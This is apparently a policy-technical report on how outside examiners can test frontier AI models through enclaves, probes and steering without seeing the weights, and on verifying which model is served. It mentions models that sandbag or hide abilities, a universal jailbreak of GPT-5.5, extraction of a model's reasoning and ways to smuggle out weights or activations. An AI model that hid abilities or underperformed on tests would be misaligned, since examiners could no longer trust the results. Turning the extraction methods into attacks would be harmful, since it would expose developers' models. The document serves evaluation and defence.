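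An examiner with access to both an interface and an enclave should explore the model through the interface, using questions it is willing to reveal, and save the enclave for sensitive ones. If the enclave stays in the host's data centre, the weights are about as safe as they are behind an interface. The examiner sees the model's answers and any code that the host leaves visible, and may learn something from the hardware. For example, a test that runs on a single H100 suggests that the model fits into 80 gigabytes of memory.

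The arrangement probably protects Singapore well enough when it tests an American company's model, since Google would gain little from stealing the prompts and could lose a lot if someone found out. But a rival state should assume that whoever holds the machine can read its prompts.

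## Inspecting a model's internals without copying them

In the Gemini evaluation, prompts went into the enclave and answers came out. An examiner looking for a hidden ability may also need access to the model's internals, which several designs would allow without exposing the weights. The idea goes back at least to the "de facto white-box access" that Casper and colleagues proposed. Apollo Research also suggested that privacy-preserving technologies might let examiners run algorithms on a model's internals without being able to copy them.

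### Recording, probing and steering from outside

In a sealed setup, the examiner sends instructions to a program inside the enclave, which carries them out and returns a result. A researcher with an open model keeps the weights on their own machine and can inspect any part of the model directly.

Suppose the examiner wants a probe for deception. They upload 500 honest answers and 500 deceptive ones, labelled. The program runs the model on them and records h, the list of activations at a chosen layer, which the examiner never sees. It then fits a list of numbers w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones, and reports how often the probe is right on examples it held back. The program can then use the probe to score new conversations.

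Steering works in a similar way. The program finds a direction v from two sets of examples, as Le and colleagues did, and adds a multiple of it while the model answers:

h → h + αv

The examiner chooses α, which sets the strength of the push, and reads how the answers change.

AISI has published an open-source tool that does much of this on very large models. It plugs into vLLM, a common program for running language models, and adds hooks, small pieces of code that copy or change the activations as each layer runs. *vLLM-Lens*, the post that introduced the tool, reports that testing three lie-detection probes on 371 examples took under five minutes with Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. That test did not use an enclave. The tool normally sends the recorded activations back to whoever requested them, so a host that ran it unchanged in an enclave would give the examiner raw activations.

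### From a proposal to a design

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes four levels of access, including de facto white-box access, and the techniques an examiner could use at each. It also compares remote testing with testing on the host's premises. Tlaie and Farrell doubted at the time that enclaves could hold models with billions of parameters.

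Tlaie then worked on an enclave design at Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the think tank's white paper and the experiment that followed it. They write for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform that Pour Demain used, so their praise for it needs some discounting. In the design, the examiner can perform four operations:

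- record activations;
- steer them;
- see which "experts" handle each token, in a model that routes its work among many specialised sub-networks;
- compute gradients with respect to the model's input.

Further controls restrict and monitor the data that leaves.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a similar architecture with three parts. Confidential computing, the hardware protection behind enclaves, keeps the weights sealed. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives examiners a standard set of commands for studying the model and returns analytical signals without the raw parameters. A governed egress pipeline then controls what leaves, to limit how much an examiner could extract. The paper offers three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, in the hope that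 more hosts will take part.

With a standard interface, examiners could write a test once and run it on several companies' models, and a host could review each command once instead of for every visit.

The ICML paper rates the first part as "production-ready", but says the instrumentation layer still has to be built and tested. "Production-ready" seems too generous when the examiner and host distrust each other. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the technology adds a useful layer of defence but has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. The TEE.fail attack became public the same month.

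### What Pour Demain ran, and what it cost

Pour Demain ran AISI's tool in an enclave on GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. This largely resolves the doubt about size that Tlaie and Farrell raised 15 months earlier. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that Pour Demain also demonstrated the access controls. But the weights were public, so the experiment didn't show that a company would trust the controls with a secret model.

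It also seems to have covered only part of what the white paper lists. AISI's tool works on the residual stream, the main list of activations that each layer reads and adds to, which is enough for recording and steering. The tool's developers don't list expert routing or input gradients among its functions, though they say it is easy to extend.

Tinfoil reports that the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4 per cent with the tool attached, compared with 6.7 per cent in ordinary use. The slowdown is greater with the tool because it has to turn off a shortcut in vLLM. A GPU normally needs hundreds of separate instructions from the main processor to produce one token, but vLLM saves time by recording the sequence once and replaying it with a single instruction. The hooks don't run during a replay, so with the tool attached the main processor has to send each instruction separately. In an enclave, each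 one takes longer because it crosses an encrypted link.

These percentages compare the same slow method inside and outside the enclave. The slowdown is much larger when compared with normal use. In timings that appear to come from a second model, a job took 0.445 seconds with the shortcut on and no enclave, and 2.168 seconds in the enclave with the tool attached, nearly five times as long. Most of the difference came from losing the shortcut. The developers of AISI's tool measured a slowdown of only about 20 per cent without an enclave, on a batch of 1,000 answers from a much smaller model, so the slowdown probably depends heavily on the workload. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version could keep the shortcut for every layer that the examiner isn't studying.

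Fine-tuning also slows down in an enclave. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, another Tinfoil post, Verma and Drean (2026) measured a loss of 18 to 32 per cent of training speed on two open models, with one run per setting. The loss was largest for LoRA, a method that saves computing by training only a small set of added weights. An examiner with little time would probably choose LoRA, and the same training would then take between 40 and 50 per cent longer than it would outside an enclave. That is a small delay for a test that could expose a hidden ability, and a company that can afford to train a leading model can afford the extra computing time.

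The choice of GPU matters more for security than for speed. Verma and Drean explain that in confidential mode, Hopper GPUs such as the H200 don't encrypt the traffic between GPUs, while the newer Blackwell generation does. When a model is spread over eight GPUs, this traffic includes partial results computed from the examiner's prompts, so a host that tapped the links in its own data centre might learn something about those prompts. An examiner with sensitive prompts should therefore insist on Blackwell or later.

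### Why only summaries can leave

Consider a hypothetical model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 activations per token, stored at two bytes each. One token then takes up

8,192 × 2 × 80 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes. A million tokens fill about 1.3 terabytes, which is more than the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte each. Agent tests use far more than a million tokens. At this rate, the 73.1 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would produce about 96 terabytes.

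A channel that can carry raw activations can therefore also carry the weights, and a host couldn't easily tell them apart because both are huge files of numbers. The activations may also reveal weights directly. If an examiner records the inputs and outputs of a single matrix multiplication, y = Ax, where A has 8,192 rows and columns, then 8,192 independent pairs are enough to solve for A. Recording only between layers makes this harder, because each layer combines several such steps, but a cautious host wouldn't rely on that.

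Summaries are many thousands of times smaller:

| What leaves after a million tokens | Size |
|---|---|
| All activations from 80 layers | 1.3 terabytes |
| All activations from one layer | 16 gigabytes |
| The average activations of each layer | 1.3 megabytes |
| One two-byte probe score per token | 2 megabytes |
| One two-byte probe score per 500-token answer | 4 kilobytes |

The host has to limit the total amount of data an examiner receives as well as its type. Even if the host allows probe scores but forbids raw activations, an examiner could submit a "probe" in which w is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, and its score would be a single raw activation. With 655,360 such probes, the examiner could read out everything the model computed for one token.

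Such a limit gives a simple mathematical bound, which holds for any egress pipeline that enforces it. Let W be the weights and Y everything that leaves during the test, and suppose that Y is at most L bits long, padded to full length if it is shorter. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ L,

where H(Y) is the information in the output and I(W; Y) is the part of it that concerns the weights. If L is 10 megabytes, the examiner can carry off at most a hundred-thousandth of a one-terabyte weight file. This is true however clever the examiner's software is, because the bound counts only what comes out.

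The bound holds only if all information leaves through the counted channel, so the examiner must learn nothing from error messages or the timing of replies, and nobody can have broken the enclave. The host also has to add up the output from every test by examiners who might pool their results. The model's ordinary answers count toward that total, at roughly four bytes per token.

But a limit on volume doesn't protect short secrets. The number of layers fits in one byte, and an examiner who requests and receives activations from layer 60 learns that the model has at least 60 layers. The interface could instead accept requests such as "halfway through the model", but Trask and colleagues list masking the model's architecture as future work. The limit also doesn't protect the examiner's questions or ensure that the program computes its summaries correctly.

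### A tool that nobody approved

These designs work best when the examiner knows in advance what to look for. Suppose a deception probe gives high scores only on questions about power grids. The model may be hiding something, or the probe may be reacting to the wording, as the blue team's probes did to double negatives. The examiner can reword the questions with the tools already approved. If the scores stay high, the examiner might next try to find which attention heads produce them. That requires new code, because a tool that records only the residual stream doesn't separate the heads.

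New techniques can require access that an examiner's existing approvals don't cover. *Activation Flow* (2026), published three months after Tinfoil's account of Pour Demain's menu, describes a way to steer a sandbagging model without recordings of its honest behaviour, which outside examiners usually lack. Using 40 correct answers as a guide, the method raised average accuracy on a set of science questions from 5 to 85 per cent across six locked models, compared with 88 per cent for fine-tuning. It needs Jacobians, which are tables showing how each number in one set changes with each number in another. Pour Demain's menu includes gradients with respect to the input, but a method that works on activations deeper inside the model would probably need new approval.

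A researcher with an open model could write the code and have an answer the same afternoon. In the sealed system, the examiner must first try the code on a substitute model, then wait while both sides review it and check the fingerprint of the rebuilt software. If each round takes two working days and the examiner needs ten rounds because most first ideas turn out to be wrong, the investigation takes 20 working days. That is the entire minimum period Charnock and colleagues recommend for the lower levels of access. Without the reviews, ten rounds might take two or three days.

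The review time in this example is invented, but Trask and colleagues conclude from their own pilots that the main bottleneck is now the coordination needed for legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost. Beers and Toner report that each party in the 2024 pilot could approve or deny every computation. That would be far too slow for a researcher who wants to try a hundred small variations in a day. A host with something to hide could also reject the tool that would reveal it, claiming to protect a trade secret.

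A language model might replace some of the human reviewers. *Auditor in a box*, a 2026 online forum post, proposes running an open-source language model inside an enclave as a trusted intermediary, and suggests that this could help even two states that distrust each other. The intermediary could read the internals of the host's model, write new tools as the investigation develops, and release only a short answer to a question both sides had agreed on. However, the agent in the AuditBench study often failed to make good use of what its tools found. Each side would also worry that the other had learned how to fool the intermediary.

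A strict limit on output seems more promising in the near term. It caps how much can be extracted no matter what software the examiner runs, so the host could allow unapproved code on a disposable copy of the model, cut off from every network, and release perhaps one kilobyte of output a day. At that rate, extracting the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take almost three million years. A member of the host's staff could read each day's output in a few minutes but might miss a short secret encoded in the last digits of a score, so the program should round the numbers. The examiner could investigate any unexpected result, but would have to describe each day's findings in less than a page.

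Few hosts have built anything like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place. Until that gap closes, an examiner who finds something unexpected through an enclave should ask to continue in an isolated room on the host's premises. There, the examiner can write new tools as needed, and the host needs to inspect only what the examiner takes out.

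## Showing that the tested model is the one in use

Whatever an examiner learns from a model's answers or internals applies only to the model on the machine. Whether the host uses or sells that same model is the problem of model identity, which involves three questions:

1. Did the same file of weights answer throughout the test?
2. Is that file the one the host serves to users?
3. Does the host hold a stronger model that it didn't show?

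More testing can't answer these questions. However often version A fails a task, examiners can't rule out that version B would succeed unless they know how B differs from A. Neighbouring versions can differ greatly, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's simulated company network. If a host had examiners test the weaker model while it used the stronger one, even a perfect test would mislead them about the model in use.

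Most research on model substitution is about protecting customers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a dishonest provider that replaces an expensive model with a cheaper, weaker one. A host under examination might give examiners a model that is weaker or safer than the one it uses. Methods for detecting substitution can help in both cases.

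### Committing to a file

The host can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights. With a standard 256-bit hash, finding two different files with the same hash would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make. The host therefore can't later pass off another file as the one it committed to. Hashing a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second.

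A hash identifies a file but doesn't show which file a computer is running. A host could publish the hash of version A and answer every question with version B. In an isolated room, if the examiners trust the machine, they can hash the file themselves before the machine loads it and again at the end of the visit. In an enclave, the approved program can hash the file for them.

The hash also changes when the host compresses the weights or saves them in another format, even if the model behaves almost identically. A host that runs one model at several levels of precision would have to publish a hash for each, and the examiner would have to test each version or assume that compression changes its behavior little.

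### Attested serving

A host can extend the commitment to its customers by running its commercial servers in enclaves:

1. The serving program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds h to the remote attestation, the chip's signed statement of what is running.
2. The customer's software compares h with the hash in the examiner's report.
3. If they match, the software encrypts the question with the enclave's public key, so that no other server can read it.

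Tinfoil's measurements on GLM-5.1 suggest that this adds little to the running cost. The host would still have to move its service onto suitable hardware, and someone would have to do the checking. Most customers probably wouldn't, but the examiner could open ordinary accounts and check from those.

Attested serving protects well against mistakes and dishonest resellers. It is much weaker against a host that controls the data centre, because an attack like TEE.fail would let the host attest to any h it chose.

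### Comparing outputs

An examiner can also look for a substitution without the host's help. During the test, the examiner saves several answers to each of a set of prompts. Later, the examiner sends the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and measures whether the new answers differ from the old ones by more than chance. One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

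Here x and x′ are two saved answers to a prompt, y and y′ are two later ones, k measures how similar two texts are, and E is an average. If the same model produced both sets, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the examiner shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculates D each time.

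In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this kind of test on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published. This shows that a model's name doesn't reliably identify what is running. It doesn't prove fraud, since a provider may compress a model to save money.

Gao and colleagues could generate trustworthy reference answers because the Llama weights were public. With a closed model, the examiner has only the answers the host supplied during the test. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat a test. Such access would also let the examiner collect reference answers to new prompts.

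Partial substitution is much harder to detect. Suppose version A answers yes to a question 60 per cent of the time and version B 50 per cent. About 400 answers from each would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the host sends only a tenth of its customers' requests to B, the combined rate is 59 per cent, and the examiner needs about 38,000 answers from A and as many from the service customers use. Using many prompts reduces these numbers, but detecting the partial substitution still takes about a hundred times as many answers.

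A host that recognises the examiner's account or prompts could send those requests to the tested model and everyone else's to a different one. The examiner should therefore use accounts that look like any other customer's. If the answers differ from those given during testing, the examiner has a reason to ask questions, but the difference doesn't prove that the host replaced the weights, because a new system prompt also changes the answers.

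### Recomputing a sample of answers

A checker with a copy of the weights can examine individual answers much more closely. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a starting number called the seed determines the random choices. If the host records every request, reply and seed, the checker can run the declared model on a random sample of the requests. The checker works out which token the seed should have selected at each position and compares it with the token in the reply.

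Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose this check to catch an attacker who smuggles weights out of a company by disguising them as ordinary replies. A reply from a substitute model should also fail the check. They stress that the checker needs to know the seed. Without it, the checker can tell only whether each token was plausible, and a closely related model would mostly choose plausible tokens too.

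If the host substitutes another model in a fraction f of its answers and the checker examines k of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f at 5 per cent and k at 60, the chance is about 95 per cent. The host mustn't know which answers the checker will choose until the host has sent them. Recomputing a finished reply usually takes less time than writing it, because a GPU can process all its tokens at once. Checking one answer in a thousand should therefore add less than 0.1 per cent to the host's computing costs.

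Even an honest host's answers don't always match exactly. The order in which a GPU adds numbers affects rounding, and that order can change with the number of requests the server is handling. The checker therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a host could hide small changes to the model within that tolerance.

The checking program needs the weights, which is the larger difficulty for a foreign examiner. The host would have to run the program in an enclave or an isolated room, and the examiner would have to trust that the records were complete and genuine.

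### Proving a calculation without showing the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used, so the checker doesn't need a copy of the weights. The usual form is a zkSNARK, a short proof that the host can send with an answer. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists four properties such a proof needs: an honest proof passes, nobody can forge one, it reveals nothing beyond the claim, and checking it takes much less work than the original calculation.

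It may seem odd that anyone can check a calculation without repeating it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the host claims that C = XW, where X contains the activations and W the weights. If X has a rows and n columns, and W has n rows and b columns, repeating the multiplication takes a × n × b steps. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

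X(Wr) = Cr.

If C is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. The check takes about an + nb + ab steps. With 1,024 tokens and a weight table of 8,192 by 8,192, that is 84 million steps instead of 69 billion, or about 800 times fewer.

This simple version still requires the checker to know W. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar shortcuts to numbers that the host has committed to but not revealed. For example, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives a construction for matrix multiplication in which the amount to prove grows with an + nb, and the host can reuse the part that concerns the weights. The random numbers must come after the host has fixed its answer, because a host that knew them earlier could tailor a false answer to pass. The paper derives them from a hash of what the host has already committed to, a standard technique called the Fiat–Shamir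 heuristic.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole tests. The developer runs a benchmark, proves that the model produced the outputs, and packages the proofs into an attestation that others can check. This prevents the developer from inventing a score or using another model's score, but not from choosing an easy benchmark or training the model on the questions.

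The main obstacle has been the time it takes to generate proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion parameters, though it notes that the preprint describes no experimental setup. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours.

### FlashProve

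In early November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model produced an answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the company built it with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It works in three stages:

1. The host commits to the weights and publishes the commitment, a 6.5-megabyte file.
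2. For each answer, the host generates a proof that ties the answer to the question and the committed weights.
3. The examiner or customer checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. It handled about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. The first stage took 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds.

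Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) summarises Anthropic's technical report, according to which FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM needs to process the same text. FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens, while VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours on the same model. These are Anthropic's own measurements, but it has published the code, and anyone with a suitable GPU can repeat them.

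This overhead is small for a short test. If an examiner asked 300 questions of 1,024 tokens each, a single H100 could produce a proof for every one in about 47 minutes. The proofs would take up 5.6 gigabytes, and the examiner could check them in about an hour and a half.

Proving every answer would take far too much computation, but a host could prove a random sample. Proving one request in a thousand would add roughly 7 to 10 per cent to the GPU time, according to Anthropic's figures. As with recomputation, somebody other than the host has to pick the sample, and only after the answers have gone out.

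The proof would appeal to a foreign examiner mainly because it doesn't depend on a chipmaker or on whoever guards the data centre. Even a rival state could write its own checking program from the published specification. Anthropic used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is secure and that a slow reference checker accepts only valid statements. The fast checker has no such guarantee, though the two checkers agreed on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, Lean proofs and running code all describe exactly the same system.

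FlashProve is currently too limited for most serious tests. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, while a long agent test can use tens of millions. It also works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. Attestable, a start-up, offers a longer window of 16,000 tokens, according to noze, and reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model. Infobae notes that Attestable hasn't published its code.

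FlashProve also requires the model to use integer arithmetic and choose tokens without randomness, while commercial models usually run on rounded decimals and choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies written with ordinary arithmetic matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This could happen even if the two agreed on nearly every token. If each token matched 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a 500-token reply would match throughout only about once in 24,000 attempts.

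A host would therefore have to serve the integer version to customers, or the examiner would have to accept a check that tolerates some deviations. Ticong points out that passing such a check doesn't establish how the text was generated. A proof also covers only the tokens that the checker selects, so the examiner should insist that it cover every token of the reply. Anthropic's team found no measurable loss of speed from covering every token.

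Customers also need a trustworthy source for the commitment, because a dishonest service could supply its own. The examiner can publish the commitment alongside the test results. A customer could then confirm that an answer came from the weights the examiner tested, whatever name the host gives them.

### When the host changes something after the test

Suppose an examiner tests version A and publishes its hash, h. Over the next month the host changes the system around the model, the model itself, or both. An honest hash of the weights in use would catch only some of these changes:

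| Change | Does h change? | Would a comparison of outputs show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that alters the main weight file | Yes | Probably, if the prompts touch on what changed |
| Fine-tuning kept in a separate file, as LoRA allows | Only if h covers that file | As above |
| Compression to lower precision | Yes | Sometimes |
| New system prompt | No | Often |
| Filters added, weakened or removed | No | Only on prompts that the filters affect |
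| New tools, or more computing time per answer | No | Mainly on hard tasks |
| Some requests sent to another model | No | Only with enough samples |

Changing one weight in a trillion produces a new hash, and so does training that removes the model's refusals, so a changed hash doesn't show whether the change matters. An unchanged hash can be more misleading, because users may assume that the whole system is the one the examiner approved.

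This matters most for claims about safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed the final safeguards worked, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. If OpenAI changed only the filters, the released weights had the same hash as those AISI had attacked, so a matching h would not have shown whether the fix worked.

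The host could publish separate hashes for the weights, any added files, the system prompt, the filters and the settings. The examiner would then know which part had changed without seeing its contents. Because a system prompt may be short enough to guess, the host should add a secret random number before hashing it. Hosts probably adjust their filters often, so the host and examiner would need to agree in advance which changes call for a new test.

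A zero-knowledge proof can cover more than the hash does. To check a FlashProve proof, the examiner needs the model's full input as well as its reply. If the host had added a hidden system prompt, the proof would not match the examiner's question, so the host would have to disclose the prompt or use a different protocol that keeps it secret. The proof would still not cover filters that run outside the model.

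### Models the host doesn't declare

All these methods start with a model that the host has declared. They can show, or make it likely, that a particular file produced a particular answer, but they give no evidence about whether the host also has a stronger model. To rule that out, the examiner would have to show that no such model exists on any computer the host controls, including ones the examiner doesn't know about.

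Developers use some models that customers can't. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic used an internal research model to translate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic reportedly described the model as roughly on a par with Claude Fable 5.1, which it had already released, so this isn't evidence that the company was concealing a much stronger one. But Anthropic chose to disclose this model, and a host that wanted to hide a model wouldn't disclose it.

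Hiding a finished model takes little equipment. A trillion-parameter model needs only about 13 H100s to hold its weights, and a large developer could set aside a few dozen GPUs without noticeably changing its electricity use. Training a model is harder to hide because it occupies far more chips for weeks or months. An examiner looking for undeclared models should pay more attention to the host's chips and how they have been used than to the model offered for testing.

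Anthropic hopes that proofs will help with this too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying proofs could contribute to "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast developers advance. If a host could account for everything its known chips did, it would have less opportunity to train another model on them. However, FlashProve produces proofs for a model's answers but not for its training, and no proof can cover a chip the host hasn't declared.

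The examiner can at least ask for a signed list of every model above an agreed size, with a hash for each. The list may be incomplete, and the examiner cannot tell this from the models on it. A signed list would still make lying riskier, because the omission could later be exposed by a leak, a former employee, or the release of a model too soon after the test for it to have been built since.

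## What can still leak to the examiner

Even without the weights, an examiner may use the model's answers to train another model, work out facts about its architecture, find out training methods, take away dangerous outputs or learn how to get past the safeguards. Most of these leaks involve far less data than a weight file, so the limits that protect the weights often don't prevent them.

### How long it would take to smuggle out the weights

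The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill about 1.05 terabytes. If the host let one gigabyte a day leave the test site, an examiner who used the whole allowance to smuggle out weights would need 1,050 days, or nearly three years. At 10 megabytes a day, it would take about 290 years. Rounding each weight to half a byte would halve these times but give the examiner a rougher copy.

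The model would be three years old by the time the copy was complete, and probably worth little. Even the looser limit therefore protects the file fairly well, provided it covers all outgoing data, including exported activations. The same limits protect other secrets much less well. The figures below assume answers of 1,000 tokens, four bytes per token and three kilobytes per page of text.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 GB a day | At 10 MB a day |
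|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1.05 TB | 1,050 days | About 290 years |
| 16 million answers | 64 GB | 64 days | About 18 years |
| 150,000 answers | 600 MB | Less than a day | 60 days |
| A 20-page account of a training method | 60 KB | The same day | The same day |

Limiting the data an examiner can take out to 10 megabytes a day would seriously hinder large-scale copying of a model's behaviour, but a limit of one gigabyte a day would barely slow it. Neither limit would stop an examiner from taking out a description of how the model works, because any limit that allows a written report also allows a description of that kind.

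### Copying behaviour

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that distillation can work without the original model's source code or internal parameters, so a competitor can do it through an ordinary interface.

Most of the evidence about large-scale distillation comes from companies that say competitors distilled their models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September 2026, Anthropic was accusing seven developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas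 chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of almost three million a day.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI said it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Three US security agencies had jointly warned about such campaigns earlier that month. China called the claims unfounded, and Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

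IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs or training data that would prove the campaigns happened. Anthropic also has a stake in the claims, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns to support American limits on chip exports. Its totals are fairly believable because it can count requests on its own servers. It is less certain who sent the requests, although Anthropic says it identified the February senders with high confidence from network addresses and other account data.

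It is also unclear how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security research, cites an earlier finding that imitation mostly copies a model's style and rarely its factual knowledge or ability. But the recent campaigns reportedly targeted written reasoning as well as final answers, and a company probably wouldn't send millions of requests a day if it gained nothing from them.

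A dishonest examiner would start with some advantages over the holders of those accounts. AISI's 500 runs of GPT-6 Astra, at up to 200 turns each, could have produced 100,000 replies, two-thirds of the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Many of the replies would resemble one another, which makes them less useful for training. But AISI also received Astra's full chain of thought, whereas Infobae reports that Alibaba and Moonshot used special techniques to extract Claude's reasoning.

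The host would find it hard to tell honest testing from distillation. Anthropic looks for signs of distillation such as a massive volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, with highly repetitive structures. A test of one dangerous ability looks much the same. If the host exempts examiners from its detection systems, it needs other safeguards. Hurel and colleagues suggest a contract that strictly prohibits "distillation-style" logging during the test. But examiners need transcripts to support their findings, so the contract would have to let them keep transcripts but forbid training on them. The host can't see whether a foreign government obeys that rule.

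### Part of a model for under $20

Answers can also reveal how a model is built. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through their ordinary interface for less than $20. This layer turns the model's last activations into a score for each possible token. The recovered numbers nearly matched the real ones, apart from a mathematical transformation that the method couldn't determine.

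The experiment also revealed each model's width, which is the length of that last list of activations. It was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and nobody had confirmed either figure before. For gpt-3.5-turbo, a more capable model, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the width. OpenAI confirmed their figure and asked them not to publish it. The researchers estimated that recovering the full layer would have cost about $2,000 for one version of gpt-3.5-turbo and $8,000 for another.

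Width gives a competitor a clue to a model's total size, but the final layer is only a small part of the model. Meta's LLaMA 65B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its final layer contains about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond this layer, and no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer's weights. They had OpenAI's permission for the experiment, warned the affected companies before publishing and deleted the data. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the method harder to use.

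These changes matter for testing because the cheapest version of the method used log-probabilities, which examiners with grey-box access would also receive. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such an examiner might be able to work out a model's width. A host could disguise the width by altering the log-probabilities slightly, as *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes. But an examiner who uses them to estimate how often a model does something rare needs accurate values. In an enclave, the approved program could calculate the estimate from the exact values and release only the result. If no enclave is available, the host should probably accept the risk, because keeping a model's width secret seems less important than running a good safety test.

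An examiner may also discover which model is behind a product. *From Models to Services* describes a technique that distinguishes 42 versions of language models with over 95 per cent accuracy after eight exchanges, even when the system prompt is unknown. A host therefore can't rely on a code name to conceal the identity of a familiar model.

### Methods, dangerous answers and weaknesses

Knowing how a model was trained would help a competitor more than knowing its width. Hurel and colleagues use the term "capability reconstruction" for learning enough about a developer's training methods to build a similar model. They rate the risk as high when the examiner can see the training data, medium when the examiner can read the model's internals and low when the examiner can only send prompts. They describe these ratings as indicative, and most of their supporting cases did not involve model testing.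 In one, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2025 with stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputing centres. He allegedly took them while he was an employee, so the case shows that people try to steal such secrets, but not that examiners are likely to.

An examiner who asks a model without safeguards for help with a weapon may receive a correct and dangerous answer that fits on one page. Giving the examiner only a score would prevent this but weaken the test. A cyber test might also uncover a flaw in widely used software, and the examiner's government could keep the flaw secret for its own use.

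Unlike the other losses, knowledge of a weakness becomes useless once the host repairs the safeguard. But the host has to know about the weakness to repair it, and a foreign examiner could report nine jailbreaks and keep a tenth secret. The host can search its logs for the tenth if the test runs through an ordinary interface, but not if it runs in a double-blind enclave, which hides successful attacks along with the examiner's other questions. The host could ask for a list of every jailbreak found, but it couldn't check that the list was complete.

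Examiners also remember what they see. Charnock and colleagues warn that an examiner who reviews several companies may inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. This could easily happen because a few organisations do much of the examining. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single study, along with some non-public information. This doesn't suggest that METR passed anything on, but its staff knew things that each company would have liked to know about the other three.

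### What leaks most in each setup

The setup a host chooses affects which losses are most likely. The ranking below is a rough judgement and assumes that the host limits what leaves an isolated room or an enclave. It includes embedded examiners, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as staff.

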